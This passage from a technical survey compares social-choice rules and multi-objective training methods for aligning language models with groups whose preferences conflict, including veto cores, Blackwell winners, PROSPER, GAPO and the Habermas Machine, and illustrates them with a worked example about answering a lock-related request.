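Quantile fairness protects every group equally, whatever its size. The proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, gives larger coalitions more power. A coalition with 30% of the votes can veto 30% of the alternatives. More exactly, it blocks an alternative if all its members prefer the same set of other alternatives to it and that set makes up more than 70% of the total. The core contains the alternatives that no coalition blocks.

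Alamdari and colleagues again measure sets of policies by volume and prove that the core is never empty if blocking requires a small extra margin. One way to find a policy in the core is to let each of $n$ groups in turn remove the $1/n$ of the volume that it likes least. With two equal groups in the lock example, each group can block any policy that it ranks in the bottom half, and the two together can block any policy that could be improved for both. As the margin shrinks to zero, the policies that remain unblocked are those that give C at least 87% of the time and use at most one of A and B the rest of the time.

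*Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) shows that, with random votes over a finite list of candidates, the core contains half the candidates on average, so another rule is needed to pick one.

A designer could instead try to please as many groups as possible. Under approval voting, a group approves a policy if it likes it at least as much as a fraction $\alpha$ of all policies, and the policy with the most approvals wins. Finding the winner is easy up to $\alpha = 1/e$, since one policy can win every group's approval. Above $\alpha = 7/8$ it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

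When groups approve only their favourite policy ($\alpha = 1$), no efficient algorithm can find a policy whose number of approvals is close to the maximum, unless P = NP. The proof turns a network into a training problem. Each node becomes a group, and each link becomes a prompt with two responses, one favoured by the group at each end. A group approves a policy only if it always gives the group's favoured response on that group's prompts, so two linked groups can never approve the same policy. Finding the policy with the most approvals then means finding the largest set of nodes with no links between them, which is known to be hard.

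The result also applies to thresholds, since a group that approves only its favourite has a threshold equal to its own best score. Checking whether one policy satisfies all the groups is a convex problem, but finding the largest number of groups that one policy can satisfy is hard in general. It is still manageable with a modest number of groups. Alamdari and colleagues use one yes-or-no variable per group, and none of their rules took more than ten minutes with ten groups.

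### The warehouse experiment

The researchers compared the rules in a simulation of five warehouses. Each warehouse can be normal, risky or having an incident, and an inspector can visit at most one per step. For each simulated agent, incidents in some of the warehouses reduce its reward. The researchers multiplied each agent's penalties by a random factor so that the agents' reward scales differed. They sampled 500,000 random policies to estimate ranks.

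They then rescaled each agent's return so that its worst policy scored 0 and its best scored 1, and measured inequality between agents with the Gini index, which is 0 when all scores are equal. For the second setting, the table also gives the geometric mean of the rescaled returns. All figures are averages over ten simulated instances.

| Rule | Gini, 5 agents with one warehouse each | Gini, 10 agents with random sets | Geometric mean, 10 agents |
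|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Max-min | 0.286 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 0.123 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.079 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda (highest total rank) | 0.023 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Highest common quantile | 0.019 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The quantile rule gave the most equal results, though it slightly lowered the geometric mean. The max-min rule did badly because it used the unscaled returns, which make an agent with a large penalty factor look worse off than the others. This shows that reward scales can distort a rule's choice, but not that ranks are the best remedy. A max-min rule applied to the rescaled returns would also be immune to the penalty factors, and the experiment didn't include one.

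Rescaling has a weakness too. If the model could also give an answer that every group finds terrible, the scores of all the other answers would move close to 1 and become almost identical.

### What counts as "all policies"

For text, the guarantee of $1/e$ is much weaker than it sounds. The centroid meets it for every group, but the centroid gives every possible response the same probability, and nearly every possible string of tokens is gibberish.

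Higher ranks don't help much either. A policy drawn at random from the whole set spreads its probability over so many strings that its average score is almost exactly that of gibberish. With a million possible responses, the standard deviation of such a policy's score is only a thousandth of that of the responses' scores. Any model that writes sentences therefore outranks practically all policies for every group, and the rule can separate these models only by tiny differences in rank near 100%.

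Volume also depends on how many versions of an answer the designer lists. Suppose the lock example lists A in two wordings, and each group values both wordings equally. C's rank falls to 0.44 for group 1, because more of the policies now favour A, and rises to 0.89 for group 2. The quantile rule then gives full instructions 27% of the time. Group 2's score drops from 0.60 to 0.49, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues expect such near-duplicates in any set of generated responses, and they warn that ordinary reward learning is also sensitive to them. They note that the number of versions reflects the developer's sampling and filtering as much as people's preferences.

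Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, replace volume with probability. They apply the veto core to single pieces of text and measure a set of texts by how often a chosen language model produces them. Adding a reworded version of A then does not distort the result, because the two wordings share the probability that A had before. Gibberish has almost no weight because the model rarely produces it. If the model gives A, B and C equally often, group 1 can block B, because it prefers A and C to B, and those two make up two thirds of the output. Group 2 can likewise block A, because it prefers B and C to A, so only C is left.

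The choice of model now matters a great deal. If the model gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, group 1 can block C, because it prefers A and has half the votes. Group 2 can't block A, because B and C together make up only 40%. The core then contains only A. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest a base model (one without later preference training), a model fine-tuned for neutrality, or a model that answers from the perspective of a randomly drawn voter. In their favourable example, a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. Any group with more than 1% of the votes that prefers neutral summaries can block the insult.

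Their algorithm samples a list of texts, picks a random voter, removes that voter's least favourite, and repeats with new random voters until one text remains. With high probability the result is in the core up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and the number of samples doesn't depend on the number of voters. Some tolerance is necessary because the exact core can be empty when there are infinitely many texts. For example, if everyone prefers each text in an endless series to the one before, everyone together can block any of them.

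A guarantee that holds in the worst case requires many samples. For a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, 30 samples are enough to contain an acceptable text, but finding it takes about 10,800 according to the formula. If voters only compare two texts at a time, that requires about 58 million comparisons, so in practice a model would have to predict most of the votes. Chooi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. In tests with preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented personas, their method reliably found texts in the core at small tolerances. Plurality voting and the Schulze rule, a majority-based method, sometimes chose texts that a sizeable coalition would block.

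### Winning against every rival

Pairwise comparisons suggest another standard that needs no reward model. Let $P(\pi,\pi')$ be the probability that a random person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$, counting ties as half. A von Neumann winner is a policy that does as well as possible against its most dangerous rival. For a single population,

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi,\pi') = \tfrac12.$$

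Some randomised policy exists that no rival beats more than half the time. A player who chooses second can always copy the other player's policy and tie, and by the minimax theorem the order of choosing makes no difference. Such a policy exists even when preferences form a cycle. If a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, every response loses to another by two to one, but a policy that gives all three equally often ties with every alternative. Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that aims for such a policy directly, has optimal welfare guarantees.

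However, the von Neumann winner follows the majority. Suppose the groups in the lock example always choose the response they value more. If group 1 has 51% of the people, A beats both B and C, and the winner always gives A. If the groups are exactly equal in size, all policies tie, so the standard excludes none of them.

Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, keep the comparisons on different criteria apart. A contest between two policies then produces a vector of win rates, one per criterion. The designer specifies a target set of acceptable vectors, and the Blackwell winner is the policy whose win rates stay closest to that set against the worst rival:

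$$\min_\pi \max_{\pi'} \; d\big(P(\pi,\pi'),\, S\big).$$

Here $S$ is the target set, and $P(\pi,\pi')$ is now a vector. Their criteria are qualities such as comfort and speed, but a designer can treat each group as a criterion. If the target is to win at least half the time with every group, and distance is measured by the largest shortfall in any entry, the Blackwell winner is the policy with the highest guaranteed win rate across all groups and rivals.

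With two opposed groups, that guarantee falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Suppose the only responses are A, which group 1 prefers, and B, which group 2 prefers, and a policy chooses each with probability 0.5. Against a rival that always gives A, the policy ties half the time and loses the other half with group 1, so its win rate is 0.25, counting a tie as half a win. The same happens with group 2 against a rival that always gives B. Any other mixture does worse with one of the groups. With ten groups that each prefer a different response, the best guarantee is 0.05.

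The order of play now matters. If the rival had to commit first, the policy could copy it and get 0.5 with both groups. The feasibility test for thresholds worked because both orders gave the same value, which a designer can't rely on here.

### Why C loses

Adding C to the list doesn't change the result. Group 1 ranks the responses A, C, B and group 2 ranks them B, C, A. If a policy gives A with probability $a$ and B with probability $b$, its worst win rate is $a/2$ with group 1, against a rival that always gives A, and $b/2$ with group 2, against a rival that always gives B. The best policy therefore gives A and B with equal probability and never gives C. A policy that always gives C has a worst win rate of zero, because group 1 prefers A to C.

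In the lock example, the coin toss is worth 0.5 to each group and C is worth 0.6, so both groups would be better off with C. The rule doesn't select C because it ignores how strongly anyone prefers one response to another. If C were worth only 0.3 to each group, the rankings would be the same, but the coin toss would be the better choice. The quantile rule selects C because it uses the gaps between each group's own scores, without comparing gaps across groups. The veto core selects C from rankings alone, by counting how much of the model's output a group prefers to C. The Blackwell winner depends only on the worst rival, so one slightly better response is enough to rule C out.

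The answer changes if people choose inconsistently. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, group 1 picks A over C only 55% of the time, so C guarantees a win rate of 0.450, compared with 0.427 for the coin toss. Multiplying all the rewards by five would make choices more consistent and put the coin toss slightly ahead again (0.274 against 0.269). Using pairwise wins removes the zero-point problem, but the result still depends on the scale of the rewards.

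### The driving study

Bhatia and colleagues tested Blackwell winners with simulated self-driving cars. Fifty people compared five driving policies on five criteria, including aggressiveness, predictability and collision risk, and also said which they would prefer overall. The overall favourite also won under all nine weightings of the criteria that the researchers tried. The researchers had fixed two target sets in advance, and each produced a randomised mixture of the five policies. Another 41 people compared these mixtures with the original policies.

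One mixture lost to the favourite, which 71% of people preferred. The other mixture beat the favourite, with the support of 27 out of 41 people (66%). The researchers report a p-value of 0.03 for the win, but they tested two mixtures, and a standard correction for this would raise it to about 0.06. Whether a mixture won also depended on the target set, and the researchers leave open how to choose a good one.

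The car switched between policies several times during a drive, so passengers experienced a blend. A chatbot that chooses between A and B by coin toss gives each user only one of them, so evidence that people like a mixture of driving styles doesn't directly apply to single answers.

For a fixed list of options, a Blackwell winner is the solution to a convex optimization problem. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best guarantee requires a number of comparisons that grows roughly as $d^2k/\varepsilon^2$ for $d$ options and $k$ criteria. This is practical for five driving policies but not for every response a language model could write.

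### A version for language models

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, adapt the idea to language models by restricting the rival. Their Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner is the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{k}\,\min_{\pi'} \; P^k(\pi,\pi'\mid x) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big],$$

where $P^k$ is the win rate on criterion $k$. The KL penalty applies to the rival, not to the policy in training. A rival that strays far from the reference model pays for it, so the policy mainly has to beat responses that the reference model might plausibly give.

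The penalty also makes the problem much easier to solve. For a given policy and criterion, the best rival has a closed form, which raises the reference model's probabilities for the responses that the policy is less likely to beat. Substituting this formula removes the rival from the problem, so there is no second model to train. The remaining minimum is over a short list of criteria, and the algorithm can check each one.

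C still scores lower than a coin toss between A and B in the regularised version. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reference model that gives the three responses equally often, and groups that choose consistently, the value of the coin toss rises from 0.25 to 0.35, while C's is 0.11. The coin toss scores higher than C at any positive $\beta$ if the reference model gives A and B equally often.

PROSPER, the training algorithm that Zhang and colleagues derive, repeats four steps:

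1. Sample responses to each prompt from the current policy and from the reference model.
2. Have a judge compare them on every criterion, and find the criterion on which the current policy does worst for that prompt.
3. Score the sampled responses by how often they win on that criterion, giving more weight to the reference responses that are hardest to beat.
4. Adjust the policy by regression, so that better-scoring responses become more probable.

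They prove that at least one of the policies produced over $T$ rounds is close to the best. One part of the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the other depends on how accurate the regression is. The second part grows with the square root of the largest factor by which the best policy raises any response's probability above the reference model's. If the best policy raises a response's probability from one in a million to one in two, this part is multiplied by about 700.

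In the experiments, a language model wrote a checklist of criteria for each prompt, and another language model, Qwen3-14B, acted as the judge. Judging one item at a time produced fewer circular preferences than giving a single overall verdict, but didn't eliminate them. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their main baseline, RLCF, combines the checklist scores into a weighted sum. The table shows the 7B results on two benchmarks of chat and instruction following, where higher scores are better.

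| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER with one overall score | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER with the reference model as rival | 47.6 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

On held-out prompts, the judge also preferred PROSPER's responses to the original model's about three quarters of the time and to RLCF's about two thirds of the time. This comparison is somewhat biased towards PROSPER because the same judge supplied the training signal.

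Keeping the criteria separate clearly helped on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval, the 7B version with one overall score did just as well, and slightly better after adjusting for length, but the 3B version was far behind (24.7 against 35.8). Training slightly lowered the 7B model's average over five other benchmarks, covering instruction following, knowledge and reasoning, from 72.6 to 71.7.

None of the criteria represented a group of people. A single good response can usually satisfy every item on a checklist, such as covering a topic and keeping to a word limit, so these results are closer to the lock example with an excellent C than to one with opposed groups. If the criteria were groups, PROSPER would find the worst-off group separately for each prompt. A group's wins on one topic then couldn't offset its losses on another, but when two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, PROSPER's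 target policy could still be the coin toss.

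## Apparent conflicts caused by scarce data or stalled training

The feasibility test relies on weights and rewards that designers estimate from limited feedback, and training can stall before it reaches the best policy. Either problem can make compatible demands look incompatible, and poor estimates can also hide a real conflict.

### Inferring weights from what people notice

Xiong and Singh don't ask people to state their weights. Group members see two responses and name the objective on which the two differ most. Someone who cares a lot about harmlessness should name it more often than someone who doesn't. The model for these answers is a softmax, in which an objective becomes more likely to be named as its weighted gap grows. If $\Delta_i$ is the size of the reward gap on objective $i$, the simplest form is

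$$P(i \mid x,y,y') = \frac{\exp(\alpha_i \Delta_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\alpha_j \Delta_j)}.$$

The designer then uses maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the recorded answers most probable.

In the lock example, A (full instructions) and B (declining) differ by 1 on each objective, so group 1, with weights (0.8, 0.2), chooses A 65% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of the group's estimated helpfulness weight is about 0.10. Reducing it to 0.02 takes about 2,700 comparisons. If people compare A with C (the explanation with a locksmith) instead, the gaps are smaller, so the same precision takes nearly four times as many comparisons.

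The guarantee that Xiong and Singh prove for this estimate relies on their Assumption 5.3, which ensures that the answers contain enough information to recover the weights. Some such condition is necessary, because nobody can learn a group's weights from comparisons between responses that score the same on every objective.

Near the boundary of what is achievable, a small error in a weight can change the test's result. Take $\beta = 0$ and $p = 1$, and suppose group 1 demands 0.65 and group 2 demands 0.495. A policy that gives A a quarter of the time and C otherwise is worth 0.65 to group 1 and 0.50 to group 2, so it satisfies both. But if the designer estimates group 1's weights as (0.78, 0.22), the policy seems to need to give A 28% of the time to reach 0.65, which leaves group 2 with 0.489, so the test wrongly indicates a conflict.

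An inaccurate estimate can just as easily hide a real conflict. If group 2 demands 0.505, no policy satisfies both groups. But if group 1's estimate is (0.82, 0.18), giving A 23% of the time appears to satisfy group 1, and group 2 would get 0.509.

These mistakes have little effect here. An error in group 1's helpfulness weight changes the group's estimated score by the error times the difference between the policy's helpfulness and harmlessness. That difference is about 0.25 for these policies, so an error of 0.02 changes the score by 0.005. A designer can treat any margin smaller than that as undecided. At C, helpfulness and harmlessness are equal, so the finding that both groups can get 0.6 doesn't depend on the weights.

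More answers can't correct errors in the reward gaps. If the reward models overstate both gaps between A and B by 20%, a true weight of 0.8 is estimated as 0.75. People may also take the question literally and name the objective with the larger gap, whether or not they care about it. For A and B, they would name each objective half the time. Both groups would then appear to have weights (0.5, 0.5) and C as their favourite, so the designer would see no conflict.

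### When a minority supplies few comparisons

Estimates are least reliable for small groups. If 10,000 people answer the question about A and B, the standard error of group 2's weight is about 0.10 when the group makes up 1% of them and about 0.02 when it makes up 20%.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, measured how scarce data affects MaxMin-RLHF, which trains the policy for whichever group is worst off. They repeated the film-review experiment, in which a majority prefers positive reviews and a minority prefers short ones, and varied the minority's share of the data from 1% to 20%. The minority's score fell as its share shrank, and the two groups scored about equally only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data. A policy trained on the true rewards served the minority much better, so errors in the estimated rewards caused much of the shortfall. The 20% figure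 probably depends on the dataset's size, because the accuracy of a group's reward model depends on how many comparisons the group supplies, not on its share.

Instead of fitting a separate reward model to each group, Mukherjee and colleagues write the parameters of group $u$'s reward as

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u.$$

Everyone's comparisons help train $B$, whose $K$ columns are features that any group might care about. The vector $w_u$ contains the group's weights on these features. The features serve as the objectives, except that the algorithm learns them from the data. A small group then needs only enough comparisons to determine its $K$ weights, rather than enough to train a whole reward model.

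The theory makes the remedy look better than it can be. With separate reward models, the bound on a group's error shrinks as that group supplies more comparisons. Mukherjee and colleagues' bound for the shared version shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, and it would apply even to a group that had supplied none, whose weights nobody could know.

Their analysis of how much data the max-min rule needs has a similar weakness. It relies on a lemma that the worst-off group is always the one whose own best policy is most random. But adding a constant to a group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing any group's best policy.

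The experiments compared the two approaches on film reviews and school maths problems. For the reviews, the majority now wanted short text, and the minority weighted positive text at 70% and short text at 30%. For the maths problems, the majority mostly wanted brief answers, and the minority mostly wanted guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score.

| Minority share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared features |
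|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Shared features helped most when the minority supplied little data. On the maths problems, separate models did better at 15% and 20%, possibly because the shared features couldn't represent the minority's reward exactly. The maths results are also noisy. With separate models, the minority scored lower at 5% than at 1%, even though more data should help.

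A max-min policy trained on the true rewards gave the minority 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths, more than either method achieved at any share. The groups and the rule were the same, so most of the remaining loss came from estimating the rewards rather than from the majority's demands. A developer who saw only the trained policies could easily have attributed that loss to the majority.

### Deciding whose preferences to collect

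If scarce data causes the problem, the developer can collect more, but must decide whom to collect it from. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for a fixed budget. An AI model predicts each person's choice in every comparison, and the developer can replace a limited number of these predictions with the person's real answers. A person's supervision utility is one minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them, so it equals 1 when every label is right.

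Their algorithm, WAPA, repeatedly buys the answer with the largest estimated benefit, which is approximately

$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M} \times w_i \times (U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the estimated error of the prediction for person $i$ on comparison $j$, $M$ is the number of comparisons per person, $w_i$ is the person's priority, $U_i$ is their current supervision utility, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. At $\rho = 1$ the last factor disappears. A lower $\rho$ gives more weight to people whose preferences the data represents worst.

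The true error is unknown before the person answers, so WAPA estimates it by comparing the prediction with those of three other language models. If all the models confidently make the same wrong prediction about a group, the estimated error will be small and the algorithm won't ask that group.

A developer can also set a minimum average supervision utility for each group. Maximising the average over everyone may miss these minimums even when the budget is large enough to meet them. For example, suppose the minimums are 1 for group 1 and 0.8 for group 2, the budget covers one answer, and the predictions have a squared error of 0.1 for group 1's only comparison and 0.2 for group 2's. Buying group 2's answer raises the overall average most but leaves group 1 at 0.9, below its minimum. Buying group 1's answer instead would meet both minimums.

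Ding and colleagues prove that if some allocation meets every group's minimum, then for some choice of positive group weights, at least one best allocation also meets every minimum. In the small example, weighting group 1 more than twice as heavily as group 2 is enough.

The tests of WAPA used synthetic preferences for invented personas. With true labels for 20% of the comparisons, models trained with WAPA closed 75–86% of the average gap between training only on predicted labels and training only on true labels. BAL-PM, an earlier method that combines disagreement between models with variety in the prompts, closed 50–59%.

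Choosing whom to prioritise had a large effect on the data but hardly any on the trained models. With $\rho = 1$, doubling the priority of a randomly chosen tenth of the personas raised their supervision utility by 9 to 10 percentage points. In two of the collections, the researchers trained models under four priority settings. On personas from the training data, each measure of how well the models predicted preferences varied by at most 0.13 points across the settings. WAPA beat choosing comparisons at random by at least 0.37 points, so finding the predictions most likely to be wrong mattered more than which personas were prioritised.

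The minimums in this work concern how accurately the data represents a group, not how well a policy serves it. Even perfect data about both groups in the lock example wouldn't produce a policy worth 0.7 to each. The trained models also received each persona's profile, so they could give different people different answers.

### Training that stops short of the frontier

Suppose the weights and rewards are accurate. Training can still stop at a policy that is worse than necessary for everyone. Let $J_i(\theta)$ be the expected reward on objective $i$ for a network with parameters $\theta$. A point is Pareto stationary if no direction $d$ satisfies

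$$\nabla J_i(\theta)\cdot d > 0 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

At a Pareto-stationary point, no small step helps every objective. Equivalently, some mixture of the objectives' gradients, with non-negative weights that sum to one, equals zero. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto stationary, but a Pareto-stationary point may not be Pareto optimal.

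If a designer could set each response's probability directly, stationarity would nearly guarantee that a policy is on the frontier. Each entry of $S(\pi)$ is concave in those probabilities, so if no small change helps every objective, no large change does either. The policy then maximises some weighted sum of the objectives, and it is on the frontier if every weight is positive. A network's parameters affect the probabilities nonlinearly, so the objectives need not be concave in the parameters, and a stationary point can be far from the frontier.

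Even a very simple network can come close to this. Suppose it has one adjustable number per response, turns those numbers into probabilities with a softmax, and gives A and B about half the time each and C only 0.01% of the time. Making A more likely relative to B helps one objective and hurts the other equally. Making C more likely helps both, but the gradient for C's number is proportional to C's current probability, so it is almost zero. With $\beta = 0$ and a step size of 1, gradient ascent on the average of the two objectives needs about 67,000 steps to make C common, compared with about 670 if C starts at 1%.

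Until then, each group gets 0.5. If both groups demand 0.55, C would satisfy them by giving each 0.6, so no certificate of failure exists. But the developer sees a model that has stopped improving and two objectives that pull in opposite directions, just as in a real conflict.

### Balancing the gradients

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, finds the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the objectives' gradients. If its length is zero, the current point is Pareto stationary. Otherwise, a small step along it improves every objective.

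Li and colleagues show that the step improves all the objectives in the mixture equally, which can make training inefficient. Suppose the helpfulness gradient has length 10, the harmlessness gradient has length 1, and the two are at right angles. The shortest mixture points almost entirely along the harmlessness gradient, although helpfulness could improve much faster.

The GAPO method divides each gradient by its length before finding the shortest mixture. In the same case, helpfulness then improves ten times as much as harmlessness. Dividing by the squared length raises the ratio to one hundred.

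They fine-tuned Mistral-7B with MGDA and with GAPO, using the same reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. On test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, MGDA scored 7.34 for helpfulness and 5.94 for harmlessness, while GAPO with the first kind of rescaling scored 7.48 and 7.92. A developer who had seen only MGDA's result would therefore have underestimated by about two points how much harmlessness was possible at that level of helpfulness.

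Another version, P-GAPO, accepts a user's weights on the objectives. It usually did better than training on a fixed weighted sum when the helpfulness weight was 0.4 or 0.6, but slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8.

The abstract says that GAPO converges towards a Pareto-optimal solution, but the theorems show only that a small enough step helps every objective until the model reaches a Pareto-stationary point. To save memory, Li and colleagues also compute the gradients only for the network's last layer, so a step that appears to help every objective based on that layer may not help all of them once the other layers change. Rescaling the gradients doesn't help in the stalled lock example, where the two already have the same length and point in almost opposite directions.

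### Overlooking losses, or ignoring disputed responses

To leave a stall, a model may have to get worse on one objective for a while. *Beyond Compromise* proposes Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), which tolerates such losses when the other objectives gain enough. For each token, training computes an advantage $A_k$, which is how much better or worse the outcome is than expected on objective $k$. PLC adds up the other objectives' advantages, using their weights:

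$$S_{-k} = \sum_{j\neq k}\frac{w_j}{\|w_{-k}\|}A_j,$$

where $w_{-k}$ is the list of weights without $w_k$. It then multiplies $A_k$ by a mask:

$$m_k = \begin{cases} \dfrac{2}{1+e^{S_{-k}/\tau}} & \text{if } A_k<0 \text{ and } S_{-k}\ge 0,\\[4pt] 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The model learns from the total $\sum_k w_k m_k A_k$. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness each have a weight of 0.5, and a token has an advantage of 0.5 on helpfulness and −0.6 on harmlessness. Ordinary training discourages the token, because the weighted total is −0.05. At $\tau = 0.5$, the mask on harmlessness is 0.54 and the total becomes 0.09, so PLC encourages the token. At $\tau = 0.05$, the mask removes nearly all of the negative harmlessness term.

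The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, weighting the two objectives equally. The table gives scores out of 10 from another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and scores from the reward models. Rewarded Soups averages the parameters of models trained on one objective each, and Reward in Context puts the desired rewards in the prompt.

| Method | Helpful (judge) | Harmless (judge) | Helpful (reward model) | Harmless (reward model) |
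|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 4.03 | 8.33 | −0.68 | −0.09 |
| Reward in Context | 4.41 | 8.56 | 1.42 | −0.10 |
| GAPO | 5.18 | 8.87 | 1.72 | −0.33 |
| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 1.93 | 0.18 |

PLC scores best in every column. By these measures, GAPO's policy was not on the frontier, so part of the apparent trade-off again came from training.

The model labelled as trained only for helpfulness has the lowest helpfulness score from the judge, so some labels are probably swapped. The reported spread measures variation across test prompts, not across repeated training runs. In a test of $\tau$ on humour and helpfulness, the combined score fell, rose and fell again as $\tau$ increased (2.72 at 0.05, 1.66 at 0.5, 2.38 at 1 and 1.77 at 5), which suggests that runs vary a lot.

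The mask also treats a real trade-off the same way as a stall. Suppose the policy in the lock example already gives C almost every time, which is optimal for equal weights when $\beta = 0$. Compared with C, A is 0.4 more helpful and 0.6 less harmless. Ordinary training discourages A, but PLC with $\tau = 0.05$ ignores the drop in harmlessness and encourages A, and does the same for B. The policy then moves away from C and ends up giving A and B about equally often, which is the stall PLC is meant to help it escape. At $\tau = 1$ the mask is weak enough for the policy to stay at C.

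*Beyond Compromise* proves that PLC converges, but the proof assumes that advantages shrink to zero near the solution. In the lock example they don't, because A remains more helpful and less harmless than C however long training lasts. We can't predict how a language model will behave from three responses, but helpful answers that carry some risk are common enough to make the assumption doubtful.

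*GD2PO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) takes the opposite approach and ignores any response that is better than average on one objective and worse than average on another. In the stalled lock example, this removes A and B from training, so the model learns only from the C responses it produces. But it also removes A and B when helpfulness has a weight of 0.9, even though A would then be the best response. A softer version keeps a response if its weighted gains and losses don't cancel too much.

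With Qwen2.5-7B, ignoring disputed responses raised the average of helpfulness and harmlessness scores from 5.60 to 5.70. Liu and colleagues also tracked how many responses had conflicting signals. When they trained models to use software tools, some models had many conflicts early and few later. Conflicts between helpfulness and safety lasted throughout training. Both a real trade-off and the stalled coin toss between A and B would produce that pattern, so a developer can't tell from a persistent conflict rate which one is the cause.

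PLC could be particularly risky for minorities if a developer applied it to groups instead of objectives. Suppose three groups have equal weights and $\tau$ is 0.05. If a response has an advantage of 0.2 for two groups and −0.2 for the third, the mask removes over 99% of the third group's loss. If the signs are reversed, the mask is 1 and both losses count in full. The leniency therefore favours groups that tend to want the same things. *Beyond Compromise* describes the method as accepting losses for "minority objectives" when the "dominant coalition" gains enough. These losses are supposed to be temporary, but the formula has no term for past losses, so nothing ensures that the losing side recovers them.

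The "consensus" in PLC's name refers to a balance between objectives during training. The method has no thresholds or target sets, so even if it converges as intended, it doesn't guarantee any group an acceptable score.

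## Seeking common ground, or serving groups separately

All the rules so far choose a compromise among responses the model can already give, and they give everyone the same policy. A developer can instead have the model write a new text that people with opposed views would endorse, much like finding a better version of C (the explanation with a locksmith). Or the developer can give each group its own policy, so that nobody has to compromise.

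### Statements that opposed people endorse

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a model to write statements that people with different views could agree with. Small groups of people in the UK answered political questions such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?", with each person writing a short opinion. A language model with 70 billion parameters drafted 16 statements from these opinions, and a reward model predicted how strongly each group member would agree with each draft.

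The reward model takes the question, the draft and one person's written opinion as input, so a single model can score the same draft differently for each group member. A welfare function combines the predicted scores, and the group sees the draft with the highest combined score. The main experiments combined scores by averaging them.

In one randomly chosen example, two people thought speed limits were mostly fine and a third wanted them lowered to reduce pollution and deaths. The model generated a statement that the current limits were appropriate, that enforcement near schools should be stricter, and that drivers could be taught about fuel use and pollution. This matched the majority's view of the limits and included some of the dissenter's reasons.

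Participants preferred the model's statements to those of prompted models more than 70% of the time. They also preferred its best statement to the best opinion written by another member about 65% of the time, although those members weren't trying to write a consensus. Members of the same group started on different sides of about half the questions. In 40.8% of those cases, at least one of the model's statements won some degree of agreement from everyone.

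Bakker and colleagues also checked whether the model was just writing text that anyone would like, by silently leaving out one or two of the five opinions. Members whose opinions the model hadn't seen rated their agreement 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale, while their ratings of the statement's quality hardly differed. So the statements depended on who had contributed, but the loss in agreement was modest, perhaps because someone else in the group often held a similar view.

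Replacing the average with the max-min rule made no reliable difference to the average rating or the lowest rating. One draft may usually have suited everybody best, as C does in the lock example, or the 16 drafts may have been too similar for the choice of rule to matter.

### The Habermas Machine

A later system from Google DeepMind, the Habermas Machine, adds a round of criticism and replaces the welfare function with a simulated election. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. A typical group had five members, and each question took about 15 minutes:

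1. Each member privately writes an opinion.
2. The system drafts many statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and runs an election on the predicted rankings.
3. The members rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the members vote again.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the system, argues for using rankings rather than averaging people's scores. Averaging assumes that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared, and it rewards people who exaggerate. An election rule such as the Schulze method, the essay's example, also stops the near-duplicates that Halpern and colleagues warn about from splitting the vote. In simulations by Chooi and colleagues, however, the Schulze method sometimes chose texts that a sizeable coalition would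 block.

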